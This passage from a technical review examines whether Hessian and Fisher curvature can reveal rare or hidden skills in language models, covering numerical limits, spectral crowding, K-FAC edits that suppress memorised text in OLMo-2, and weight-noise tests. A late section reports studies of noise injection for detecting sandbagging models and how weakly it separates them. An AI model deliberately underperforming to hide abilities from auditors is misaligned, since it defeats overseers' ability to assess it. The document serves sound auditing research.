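If the step size ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points and the result is an average over that stretch. If ε is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding error. On Pythia-160M, outliers stood out clearly only for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. An auditor who chose the wrong step size would therefore miss the network's outliers.

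The 120-billion-weight run used a step size within this window, but the window may be different for a larger model. The step has total length ε, so each weight moves less when there are more weights. At ε = 10⁻⁴, a typical weight moves by about 8 × 10⁻⁹ in Pythia-160M but only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the 120-billion-weight model. That is less than the 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ movement in the Pythia run that failed at ε = 10⁻⁵. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so a change of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a weight of that size would usually be lost to rounding.

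The large eigenvalues could still be real. If their eigenvectors are concentrated in few weights, those weights move much further and the product is more accurate. Granziol and Juarev also found a stable spectrum over the same window for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, and saw no obvious numerical artefacts at 120 billion. Repeating the run with a larger ε would be a good check, since real eigenvalues should not change.

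### Is sampling noise the main obstacle?

Sampling noise seems fairly unimportant in small language models. The Pythia-160M spectrum hardly changed as the sample grew from 1% to 30% of the text subset. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* compared 10 million tokens with 100 million and found no significant difference, even among the small eigenvalues. The tenfold increase should have reduced the noise scale by a factor of about 3.2, so noise probably did not determine the shape of the spectrum.

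Both of these models have fewer than 170 million weights, though, and the spectra of Granziol's larger models did change with the amount of text. A stable spectrum also doesn't guarantee that every eigenvector is accurate. If a skill appears in one passage in a million, about one in ten samples of 100 million tokens, split into passages of 1,024 tokens, would contain it.

Even with unlimited text and a perfect computer, an auditor would find it harder to detect a rare skill in a language model than in the simple spiked model. The skill would be easy to find in the spiked model because all but a handful of the other eigenvalues would be zero. In a language model, a great many other eigenvalues would be nonzero, making the skill's own eigenvalue harder to pick out.

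### Crowding

*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained networks, including language models, follow a power law, with the k-th largest roughly proportional to 1/k^α for some exponent α. An earlier study of image networks, *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), found an exponent of about 1.

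*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* used far deeper Lanczos runs to measure the exponent in its 168-million-weight language model. In the tail of the spectrum, the exponent was about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the full Hessian. The spectrum often also had a separate head, with about as many eigenvalues as there are tokens in the model's vocabulary (8,192). The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the last layer, which gives each token its score. The head looks like the language-model version of the class outliers in image classifiers, except that its thousands of outliers form a nearly continuous slope.

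The work of Kunstner and colleagues suggests why. The k-th most common word in a language has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law), and in their linear classifier each class's curvature came to follow its frequency. If every token had the same conditional curvature h, the p·h rule and Zipf's law would together give a spectrum with an exponent of 1. A rare skill would then be surrounded in the spectrum by many others of similar rarity. This can explain only the head of the spectrum, because the tail contains far more eigenvalues than the vocabulary has tokens.

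Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is 1,000/k, and a rare skill has curvature h = 1,000 on its own examples, the same as the sharpest direction in the average loss has. If a fraction p of all examples use the skill, its eigenvalue is 1,000p, so its rank is about 1/p.

| Skill frequency | Eigenvalue | Rank | Gap to the next eigenvalue | Eigenvalues within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
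| 1/1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 200 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.0000001 | 20,000 |
| 1/10,000,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 0.00000000001 | 2 million |

The gap is approximately 1,000/k², so halving the frequency of a skill cuts the gap to a quarter. To detect a skill with a frequency of 1/1,000, an auditor would have to notice 201 eigenvalues in a stretch of the spectrum that would otherwise contain 200. More examples would not help, because the neighbouring eigenvalues are not sampling noise. If the power law held over the whole range with the exponent of 0.65 measured for the full Hessian, the same skill would rank about 41,000th instead of 1,000th.

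The auditor could instead examine the eigenvectors one by one. But the Lanczos method finds the outermost eigenvalues first, so isolating the 1,000th takes at least 1,000 steps. Each step needs one Hessian-vector product, which takes 24 GPU-hours, so the total is at least 24,000 GPU-hours. Isolating the millionth would take at least 24 million GPU-hours, plus 280 petabytes to store the vectors of a 70-billion-weight model.

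Even then, the skill might not have its own eigenvector. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which implies that a small change to a matrix can rotate an eigenvector a lot if its eigenvalue is close to another. Suppose the skill's direction has curvature 1 and its nearest neighbour has 1.001. If ordinary text adds an off-diagonal entry of 0.001 between them, a millionth of the largest eigenvalue, the best-matching eigenvector has a squared overlap of 0.72 with the skill's direction. If the entry is 0.01, the squared overlap falls to just over half, so the two directions are almost evenly mixed. With hundreds of close neighbours, the skill could be spread across many eigenvectors without being the main part of any.

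Crowding is less of a problem if the skill's conditional curvature is far higher than that of anything common. With h = 1,000,000 in the example above, a skill with a frequency of 1/1,000 would have an eigenvalue equal to the largest in the spectrum. No one has shown that rare skills in language models generally have curvature this high.

The power law is also untested in the largest models. Granziol and Juarev note that earlier power-law measurements covered only models with fewer than a billion weights, and ten Ritz values are too few to test for a power law. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* covered only one architecture at one size. But unless large models have very different spectra, they should be at least as crowded as small ones, because they have more weights and more skills.

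### Rescaling the weights

The optimiser Adam takes larger steps for weights whose gradients are usually small, which suggests a way to make rare skills more visible. Suppose certain weights serve only one skill and have a gradient of size g when a passage uses it. If the model trains on one passage at a time, Adam's running average of the squared gradient is about p·g². Adam divides by the square root of this average, so the skill's curvature after rescaling is

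p·h/(√p·g) = √p·h/g.

A frequency of 1/1,000 now reduces the curvature by a factor of 32 instead of 1,000.

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* measured spectra rescaled in this way and found extreme outliers when the model had trained on large batches. The outliers' eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one kind of layer. The paper tentatively attributes them to nearly dead neurons, which hardly ever activate and whose gradient averages had fallen almost to zero. Dividing by a number close to zero produces a huge curvature whether or not the neuron is useful, so an auditor using this method should expect many false alarms.

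Rescaling also left the power law in the tail unchanged. It might move some rare directions up the ranking, but the eigenvalues overall remain just as closely spaced.

### Do the layers curve separately?

Measuring one layer at a time would take less compute. It would also reduce crowding, because each layer has fewer eigenvalues. This works only if the Hessian is approximately block-diagonal, meaning the entries linking different layers are small. Many practical methods, including K-FAC, assume this.

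Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption with a random probe v covering all the layers. For each layer, they computed the product twice, once with all the weights moving along v and once with only that layer's weights moving, and compared the resulting changes in that layer's gradient. If layers did not interact, the two results would be identical, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine of 1.

| Model | Text | Layers | Relative error | Cosine |
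|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B | Wikipedia articles | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek coder, 1.3 billion weights | Code, after fine-tuning on it | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

They conclude that the approximation can fail catastrophically. The Qwen result is good evidence that interactions between layers are substantial in total. For a random probe, the contribution from a layer's own weights should be roughly perpendicular to the combined contribution from all the other layers, so the squares of the relative error and the cosine should add up to about 1, and they add up to 0.98. The combined contribution from the other 27 layers therefore has about nine times the squared length of the layer's own contribution.

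One can infer very little from this total about any one pair of layers. Each of the 27 other layers might contribute a third as much as the layer itself in squared length, or nine might contribute as much as the layer itself and 18 nothing. Weak links also add up, so the relative error would still be 0.46 if every other layer's contribution were only a tenth as long as the layer's own. To study a particular pair, one would move the weights of one layer and measure how the gradient changes in the other. The experiment already computed the products needed for this, but the comparison used only the part belonging to the layer that moved.

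The DeepSeek result is harder to trust. The squares add up to 1.47. If the products were exact, this would mean that the other layers cancelled a layer's own contribution in almost every case, and there is no reason for a random probe to produce that pattern. Rounding error would easily produce it, because two results that consist mostly of independent errors have a cosine near zero and a relative error above 1. The differences were also about 19 times smaller in absolute terms than for Qwen, which makes rounding error more plausible. Granziol and Juarev attribute the low cosines to strong interactions between layers, and the higher cosine in the final layer to less mixing after it. They could test this by computing the same product at two step sizes.

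Other work suggests that treating layers separately loses less than these figures imply. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 150 million weights using the Gauss–Newton matrix to choose each step. Training reached a target loss in 54 steps with the full matrix, 78 without the terms linking different layers, and 292 with SOAP, a strong existing optimiser.

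Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, studied small networks that classify handwritten digits. Dropping the links between layers caused less error than the further simplifications in K-FAC, though it accounted for a larger share of the error in deeper networks. Dong (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, found that the Hessian comes closer to block-diagonal as the number of classes grows, so it should be closer to block-diagonal in language models, which have large vocabularies. But according to Hong and colleagues, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation.

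These findings are compatible with the Qwen result, partly because Abreu and colleagues used the Gauss–Newton matrix, while Granziol and Juarev used the full Hessian. Hong and colleagues point out that in networks with ReLU units, the difference between these two matrices can have nonzero entries only between layers. This is not exactly true of Qwen, because its units are smoother and its blocks contain several weight matrices, but its full Hessian may well have stronger links between layers than its Gauss–Newton matrix.

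An optimiser needs accurate curvature mainly along the directions in which it moves, but a test with a random probe weights all directions equally on average. In Qwen-0.6B, a rare skill's direction would account for about one part in 600 million of the probe's squared length, so the test would give almost exactly the same result whether the skill was confined to one layer or spread over all 28.

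## Memorised text and rare facts in the flat directions of OLMo-2

An auditor who cannot isolate one rare skill's eigenvector in a crowded spectrum could still remove all the flat directions at once and see what the model loses. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this to OLMo-2, an open language model whose training text is public, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They wanted to stop the model from reciting its training data. The edited model recited far less and kept most of its reasoning ability, but it lost some of its factual knowledge and arithmetic ability.

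### Why a sharp memory looks flat in the average

Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorised example curves sharply. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples, and a direction that is sharp for one example can be nearly flat on average. They therefore looked for memorised text among the flattest directions.

Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. The loss on each passage has curvature 100 along a direction that no other passage uses, and curvature 1 along a grammar direction that they all use. When the loss is averaged over all 1,000 passages, its curvature is only 0.1 along each passage's own direction but still 1 along the grammar direction. The 0.1 follows from the p·h rule with p = 1/1,000 and h = 100.

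Averaging only dilutes the sharp directions of individual examples, because contributions to the Fisher matrix cannot cancel. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, estimate that averaging scales each example's contribution by about one over the number of examples. Merullo and colleagues instead write that these directions largely cancel in the average.

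The evidence that the loss curves sharply for memorised text on its own is somewhat indirect. Two of the earlier studies that Merullo and colleagues cite measured how the loss curves as the input changes, rather than as the weights change. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that when noise disturbs a language model's early layers, its later layers recover less well on memorised sequences than on others. This suggests that memorised text depends on more fragile computations, but isn't a measurement of curvature.

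The flatness may also have a second cause. A model that has memorised a passage is probably almost certain of each next token, and near-certainty lowers the curvature. Even on that passage, the loss could then be fairly flat for tiny changes to the weights and rise steeply only after a larger change. The experiments on OLMo-2 do not separate the effect of rarity from that of certainty.

### The K-FAC procedure

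For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W is gaᵀ, where a is the input to W and g is the gradient with respect to its output. The curvature along a direction uvᵀ, for unit vectors u and v, is therefore the average of (u·g)²(v·a)². K-FAC replaces this with the average of (u·g)² times the average of (v·a)². This cuts the number of entries to store from 2 × 10¹⁵ to 138 million for a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, the size used in the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2.

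Merullo and colleagues edited the model as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model in sequences of 512, recording a and g at each matrix. The gradients use next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, as the Fisher matrix requires.
2. Average aaᵀ to get the activation covariance A, and average ggᵀ to get the gradient covariance G.
3. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ. K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix of W by the Kronecker product G ⊗ A, which has an eigenvector uᵢvⱼᵀ with eigenvalue λᵢμⱼ for every pair.
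4. Rewrite W as a sum of these components, where the amount of each is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Keep the components with the largest λᵢμⱼ until they account for 60% of the total curvature, set the others to zero and rebuild W.

They applied this to two of the three matrices in the feed-forward part of layers 23, 24 and 25. The model has 32 layers.

K-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that activations are unrelated to gradients. The second assumption matters a lot for rare skills. Suppose a share p of the tokens use a skill, and the directions u and v serve only that skill. The true curvature along uvᵀ is then p·h, where h is the average curvature on the tokens that use the skill. In K-FAC, p enters through both G and A, so the estimate is p²·h. With h = 1,000 and p = 1/1,000, the true curvature is 1 and the K-FAC estimate is 0.001. This error probably helps an edit meant to remove rare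 material, because it pushes that material further towards the flat end. But it would make K-FAC a poor tool for detecting a rare skill as an outlier.

The ranking in step 5 also ignores the size of each component. Setting a component to zero moves the weights a distance |Cᵢⱼ| along its direction, so the quadratic approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². Removing a large component in a flat direction can therefore raise the loss more than removing a small one in a sharp direction. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* (2026), a project to reproduce the study on the 1-billion-weight OLMo-2, includes a variant that ranks components by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ². It lists the figures expected from the original paper but no results of its own, so it isn't yet a replication.

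### How much recitation the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 training passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. They used half for tuning and half for testing. They also tested whether the model could produce the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations not used for tuning.

They compared K-FAC with two other edits. BalancedSubnet takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. Singular-value truncation, which needs no data, writes a weight matrix as a sum of components and deletes the smallest ones.

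| 7-billion-weight model | Exact recall of training passages | Exact recall of quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The K-FAC edit raises perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this adds about 0.18 to the loss. That is noticeably worse, though the edited model still writes coherent text.

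The result on quotations matters most for auditing because removing flat directions suppressed text that nobody had listed, whereas BalancedSubnet mainly suppressed the kind of passage it had been trained on. Many memorised passages evidently share something in the flat directions, even if each passage uses its own directions among them.

Some of the text is still in the model, which reproduced 23.8% of the quotations at least approximately. Shifting the position of the prompt raised the average length of the exact matches from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorised text and expect that further training could bring it back.

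They also measured how strongly different inputs activate each part of the spectrum, without removing anything. At layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorised passages did. These are averages over many passages, and an auditor could infer little about a single passage from differences of that size. Ordinary text clearly uses the flat directions too.

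Merullo and colleagues got a cleaner result from an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images, because the memorised labels were known to be wrong. The edit cut the share of these images given the memorised wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### Reasoning survives while facts and arithmetic suffer

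The edited language model kept very different shares of its original accuracy on different kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it could read a relevant article. The edit evidently damaged stored knowledge more than the ability to understand a question.

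The edited model sometimes used the right method on arithmetic problems but got the sum wrong. On one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the unedited model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It did worse on some tasks than the ranges in the table suggest. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%.

The edited model scored 81.2% on true-or-false logic expressions, up from 76.4% before the edit, so guessing does not explain why it kept its accuracy. A model that guessed at random would score about 50%, which is still about 65% of the original accuracy. Percentages of original accuracy therefore overstate how much ability remains on tasks where a model can guess the answer.

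These losses are hard to interpret. For example, accuracy on chemistry questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell from 16.3% to 12.0%, while accuracy on computer science questions stayed at about 26%. The drop in chemistry could come from lost chemical facts or from weaker calculation, which many chemistry problems also need.

### Rare facts and the effect of ordinary damage

The evidence on rarity comes from a dataset of 26 factual relations, such as the largest city of a country or the CEO of a company. Accuracy barely changed on the most common relations, but it fell by 78% of its original value on the company–CEO relation, one of the rarest.

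Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by an earlier measurement of how readily each one forms a simple linear structure inside a different model, trained on different text. This measurement only roughly tracks how often the facts appear in OLMo-2's training data, which they did not count directly. The relations also differ in ways other than frequency. For example, a company's chief executive changes more often than a country's largest city.

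A more serious worry is that a model may lose its rare facts first under any kind of damage. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports that deleting weights and storing them less precisely both remove rare answers first. The order depends on what the network has learned rather than on the type of damage.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) finds the same pattern when a model's activations are rounded. Facts that fewer other models know disappear first, even after controlling for the model's own confidence in the answer. Noise with random signs did about as much damage as the real rounding errors. If the same holds here, almost any edit would have damaged the company–CEO relation, so its loss is weak evidence about curvature.

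*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), by contrast, reports that models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on facts about obscure subjects than on facts about popular ones, across almost all of the models and compression methods tested. Merullo and colleagues also measured losses relative to the original accuracy, so the disagreement isn't simply due to one study using absolute figures and the other relative ones. It may come from how each study defines rarity. Questions about obscure subjects can also have guessable answers, such as a person's nationality, and models may still guess these correctly after compression.

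A comparison with BalancedSubnet partly tests whether any damage to the model would reduce factual recall and arithmetic as much as the K-FAC edit did. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more, yet the model kept 97% of its accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, compared with 74% after the K-FAC edit. It kept 90% of its accuracy on the word problems, compared with 66%. Edits that raise perplexity by similar amounts can therefore reduce factual recall and arithmetic by different amounts.

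But BalancedSubnet is trained to preserve performance on ordinary text, so the damage it does is unusually selective. The same results list its score on the relations dataset as 0.268, against 74.9 for the unedited model, which is either a near-total collapse or an error in units. A better control would remove random components until perplexity reached 22.8 and then compare the losses relation by relation.

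### Plain truncation and the facts it brings back

Singular-value truncation uses no information about the loss, yet it did slightly better than K-FAC on two of the three measures in the 7-billion-weight model. K-FAC did better on all three in the 1-billion-weight model. The largest difference in that model was on quotations, where recall was 27.7% after K-FAC and 39.6% after truncation.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that K-FAC and truncation may remove similar material, because a matrix's largest components could line up with the strongest patterns in its inputs. They did not test this directly, and their benchmark results do not include truncation, so it is unknown whether truncation also spares reasoning and damages arithmetic. K-FAC separated memorised from ordinary text more consistently across the spectrum, which is some reason to prefer curvature as the explanation.

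However, truncation has also improved recall of rare facts. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) deleted small components from a late feed-forward layer of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from 13.3% to 24.1%. The gains were largest for the facts that occurred least often in the training text, which they measured by counting documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

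The deleted components seemed to push the model towards common words such as "the", or towards wrong answers of the right type. The rare facts were apparently in the larger components, hidden by interference from the deleted ones. Sharma and colleagues ranked components by size, not curvature, and searched for the layer and amount of truncation that gave the best accuracy, so their result is not a direct contradiction. But it does show that rare facts are not always in the part of a network that an edit like this removes. It also means that removing part of a network can reveal an ability that tests had missed.

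### Why a common skill can sit at the flat end

The arithmetic result is the main problem with treating flatness as a sign of rarity. Numbers and sums are common in training text, but the edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may do arithmetic with many narrow patterns. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so if all pairs were equally common, a pattern that served only one pair would be used 8,100 times less often than two-digit addition as a whole. They also suggest that the flat directions may contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms that happen to have little curvature. They say they can only speculate about which explanation is right.

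A simple model suggests that the weaker parts of a common skill rank alongside the stronger parts of a rare one. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study a network that learns a mixture of tasks, each with several features. They prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the largest product of task frequency and feature strength. This product has the same form as p·h.

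Suppose the strengths within each task fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A task with a frequency of 10% has features worth 0.1, 0.025, 0.011, 0.006 and 0.004. The strongest feature of a task with a frequency of 0.5% is worth 0.005, between the fourth and fifth features of the common task. Removing everything below 0.01 would eliminate the rare task and make the common task less precise.

Huang and colleagues also trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text, adding new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. The study of factual relations could not control frequency in this way. However, the experiments did not test where the tasks lie in the curvature spectrum. Applying the K-FAC edit to the same models would show whether the rarest tasks disappear first.

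Rare knowledge may also use more directions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) compressed the vector that carries information between GPT-2's layers and checked which next-token predictions survived. A typical frequent token needed 8 dimensions, while a typical rare one needed more than 128. The difference persisted when the compression gave more weight to rare tokens, so it isn't only a result of averaging. This experiment tested activations, but if the same holds for weights, a rare skill's curvature would be spread thinly over many directions.

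Memorised text is a poor stand-in for a rare skill. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the texts language models memorise are neither unusual nor noisy. The passages OLMo-2 recites include web-page boilerplate, which the model may have seen many times. Such a passage can still be missing from the curvature measurement, which covered only about 39,000 sequences. The directions specific to that passage would then look flat because the sample never used them.

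### Tests with the exact Fisher matrix

Bernstein and colleagues tested the same idea on networks small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of approximating it with K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of pure noise with random labels, which the network could only memorise. When they kept only the sharpest 45 or so directions of the first layer, the network had nearly full accuracy on real images but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions.

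In another experiment, they gave wrong labels to 10% of the real images. When they measured curvature using only correctly labelled images, which required knowing in advance which labels were wrong, the sharp directions of the whole network favoured the real task over the memorised labels. When they included the wrongly labelled images, this separation broke down for the whole network but remained in some individual layers.

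They also calculated how much each image contributes to each direction in the first layer. The noise images contributed mostly to the flat directions. Wrongly labelled images contributed the same share across the entire spectrum, so they could not be identified by their position in it. A dangerous skill that uses ordinary words and concepts may resemble the wrongly labelled images more than the noise, which would make it harder for an auditor to find.

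In their theoretical model, a useful feature that falls below the detection threshold mixes with the directions that encode memorised noise, so removing the flat directions removes some of the feature along with some of the noise. When there is little noise to remove, it is best to keep every direction.

In a small transformer trained on regression problems, removing flat directions from one feed-forward layer made the model worse on problems it had memorised and better on new ones. The edit recovered about half of the ability to generalise that the model had lost through overtraining. The same edit to an attention layer only made the model worse. Together with the image experiments, these results are good independent evidence for the basic effect in small networks, but they don't confirm the ordering of facts and skills in OLMo-2.

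### Searching the flat end

The flat end contains a very large number of directions to search. Suppose the K-FAC eigenvalues of one 45-million-weight matrix followed the power law with exponent 0.96 that *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* measured in the tail of a language model's Gauss–Newton spectrum. About 137,000 components, or 0.3% of the total, would hold 60% of the curvature. The edit would delete the other 99.7%, which would contain memorised passages, rare facts, parts of arithmetic and many directions that do nothing.

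No label distinguishes memorised text from rare facts in the flat directions. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits to low-curvature directions, which it treats as safe to change without harming existing abilities. If rare facts are also stored there, such an edit could damage knowledge that was missing from the data used to estimate curvature, and tests of common abilities would not reveal the damage.

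Merullo and colleagues learned what they had removed by testing the edited model on existing tasks. They also needed text they knew the model had memorised, because they chose the edit's layers and thresholds by checking how much of that text the model still recited. In *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, Goodfire describes the method as not yet mature and hopes that dataset statistics could eventually replace this tuning. Until then, an auditor tuning the edit to a dangerous skill would need examples of that skill.

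## Measuring curvature on chosen examples instead of the average

An auditor who has examples of a skill can measure the loss on those alone, which raises p to 1 and restores the skill's full curvature h. Other methods start from a large mixed sample but keep each example's gradient separate, so common examples don't dilute the rare ones. Only these methods could find a skill that nobody has named, but so far researchers have applied them only to small networks.

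### Random weight noise

The simplest measurement adds random noise to every weight and records how much the loss rises on the chosen examples. Let d be a list of P independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance τ², and let H be the Hessian on those examples. Averaging the quadratic approximation over the noise gives

average rise ≈ g·E[d] + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ E[dᵢdⱼ],

where E means the average over many draws. The first term is zero because the noise averages to zero. In the second, E[dᵢdⱼ] is τ² when i and j are the same weight and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of H remains:

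average rise ≈ (τ²/2)·tr(H).

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. In the toy network, the Hessian on chemistry questions has a trace of 2, so noise with τ = 0.1 raises the chemistry loss by 0.01 on average. This rise doesn't depend on chemistry's share of the mixed set, which is only 1%. The auditor needs no gradients but needs many draws, because in this example the rise varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.014, which is larger than the average rise.

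The trace adds up all the curvature, including the bulk. Suppose the loss on the skill's examples has one sharp direction with curvature 100 and a million others with curvature 0.01. The trace is 10,100, and the sharp direction contributes about 1% of it. A network that lacks the skill also has curvature on these examples, because it still uses grammar and general knowledge to predict them. A large trace therefore means that the loss is sensitive to small changes in the weights, which is weak evidence that the network has the skill.

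### Capability basins

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models along random directions and measured benchmark scores instead of loss. The models had 7 to 8 billion weights, and the benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests. The scores hardly changed up to a certain distance from the original weights, then collapsed. Chen, Wei and colleagues call the region where scores hardly changed a basin.

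For Qwen2.5-7B, more than 90% of random directions leave the refusal score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight, with 99% confidence. This flat region, or basin, is wider in larger models. In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, the scores decline smoothly as noise increases, with no clear basin.

The trace formula predicts that loss rises in proportion to τ² from the start, with no flat floor. This is compatible with the flat basin seen on benchmarks because each answer is scored right or wrong, and a small drop in confidence doesn't change the score. Chen and colleagues found a smooth landscape when they used benchmarks based on likelihood. They argue that right-or-wrong scoring isn't the whole explanation, since models within the basin often wrote quite different sentences and still reached the right answer.

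They also searched for the most damaging direction, using steps of the same length as the random ones, and every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Much of the contrast comes from how much of the step lies along any one direction. Noise of 0.01 on each of 7 billion weights is a step of length about 840, but it moves the weights only about 0.01 along any one eigenvector, so a direction with curvature 1,000 adds only about 0.05 to the loss. If the whole step lies along a single direction, the quadratic approximation predicts a rise of about 350 even with a curvature of 0.001. The approximation would fail long before the loss rose that much, but random noise clearly can miss a very sharp direction.

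This makes it harder for an auditor to detect a rare skill by its fragility. Basin width also has no established link to rarity. The coding basin was narrower than the general one in Llama and Qwen, while the refusal basin was narrow only in Mistral. Measuring a basin also requires a benchmark for the ability and a model that displays it, because a score already at its minimum cannot fall.

### Noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

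In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) used noise to test whether a model is withholding a skill. Noise should rarely help a model that is already doing its best, but it may raise the score of a model that withholds a skill, by disrupting whatever makes it underperform before damaging the skill itself. They found that noise sometimes improved the scores of underperforming models, while other models tended to get worse.

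*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a training course project, reproduced the main effect on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The model was prompted to do badly on school mathematics problems. Adding noise raised its score for some random seeds but not others.

The quadratic approximation may explain this dependence on the seed. A model that avoids the right answers is not at a minimum of the loss on those answers, so the gradient g is not zero. A single draw of noise then changes the loss by roughly τ|g| in either direction. This term averages to zero over many draws, but it lowers the loss in some of them. The trace can also be negative here, because large errors allow more negative curvature. The loss would then fall even on average. Noise strong enough to change a model's answers may be too large for either argument to hold exactly.

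*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports a version of the test run after the blind exercise had ended, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming and on which tasks. They used low-rank noise, which disturbs the weights in a coordinated pattern instead of one by one. For each task, they divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where the model was underperforming and 1.038 (spread 0.076) on tasks where it performed normally.

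The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to classify individual cases. If both sets of ratios follow a bell curve with the stated spread, a cutoff halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the underperforming cases and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. The team calls the test unreliable and concludes that it cannot distinguish deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to bring out a model's ability. The effect was also much weaker than in models that were only prompted to underperform, where the ratio was typically about 2.

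Taking the best of several noise levels can make a model appear to improve by chance. Suppose noise has no effect on a model that gets 50% of questions right, and the auditor tests it at five noise levels with 400 questions each. The best of the five scores will average about 53%, a ratio of 1.06 to the model's true score. A fairer test would choose the noise level on one set of questions and measure the improvement on another, but this would require even more runs, and the team already found the number of runs burdensome for long tasks.

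### Grouping examples by their gradients

Noise tests need a benchmark for the skill. Another approach is to find examples that depend on the same weights, without saying in advance what they have in common. In an early attempt, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn separate units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, roughly in order of how often each is useful. If two predictions rely on the same unit, their gradients should point in similar directions.

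"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million weights outside its embeddings, predicted correctly and with confidence. It computed the gradient for each token, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and used spectral clustering to sort the tokens into 400 groups. In most groups, the model predicted the same token for the same reason, such as a particular phrase or piece of formatting. Some groups were more abstract, including one in which the model continued numbered sequences, so the predicted tokens were different numbers.

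Rescaling the gradients removes one of the problems with average curvature. A token that the model predicts with near certainty has a tiny gradient, but after rescaling it counts as much as any other. The angle between the gradients of two chemistry tokens also doesn't depend on how many news tokens are in the sample.

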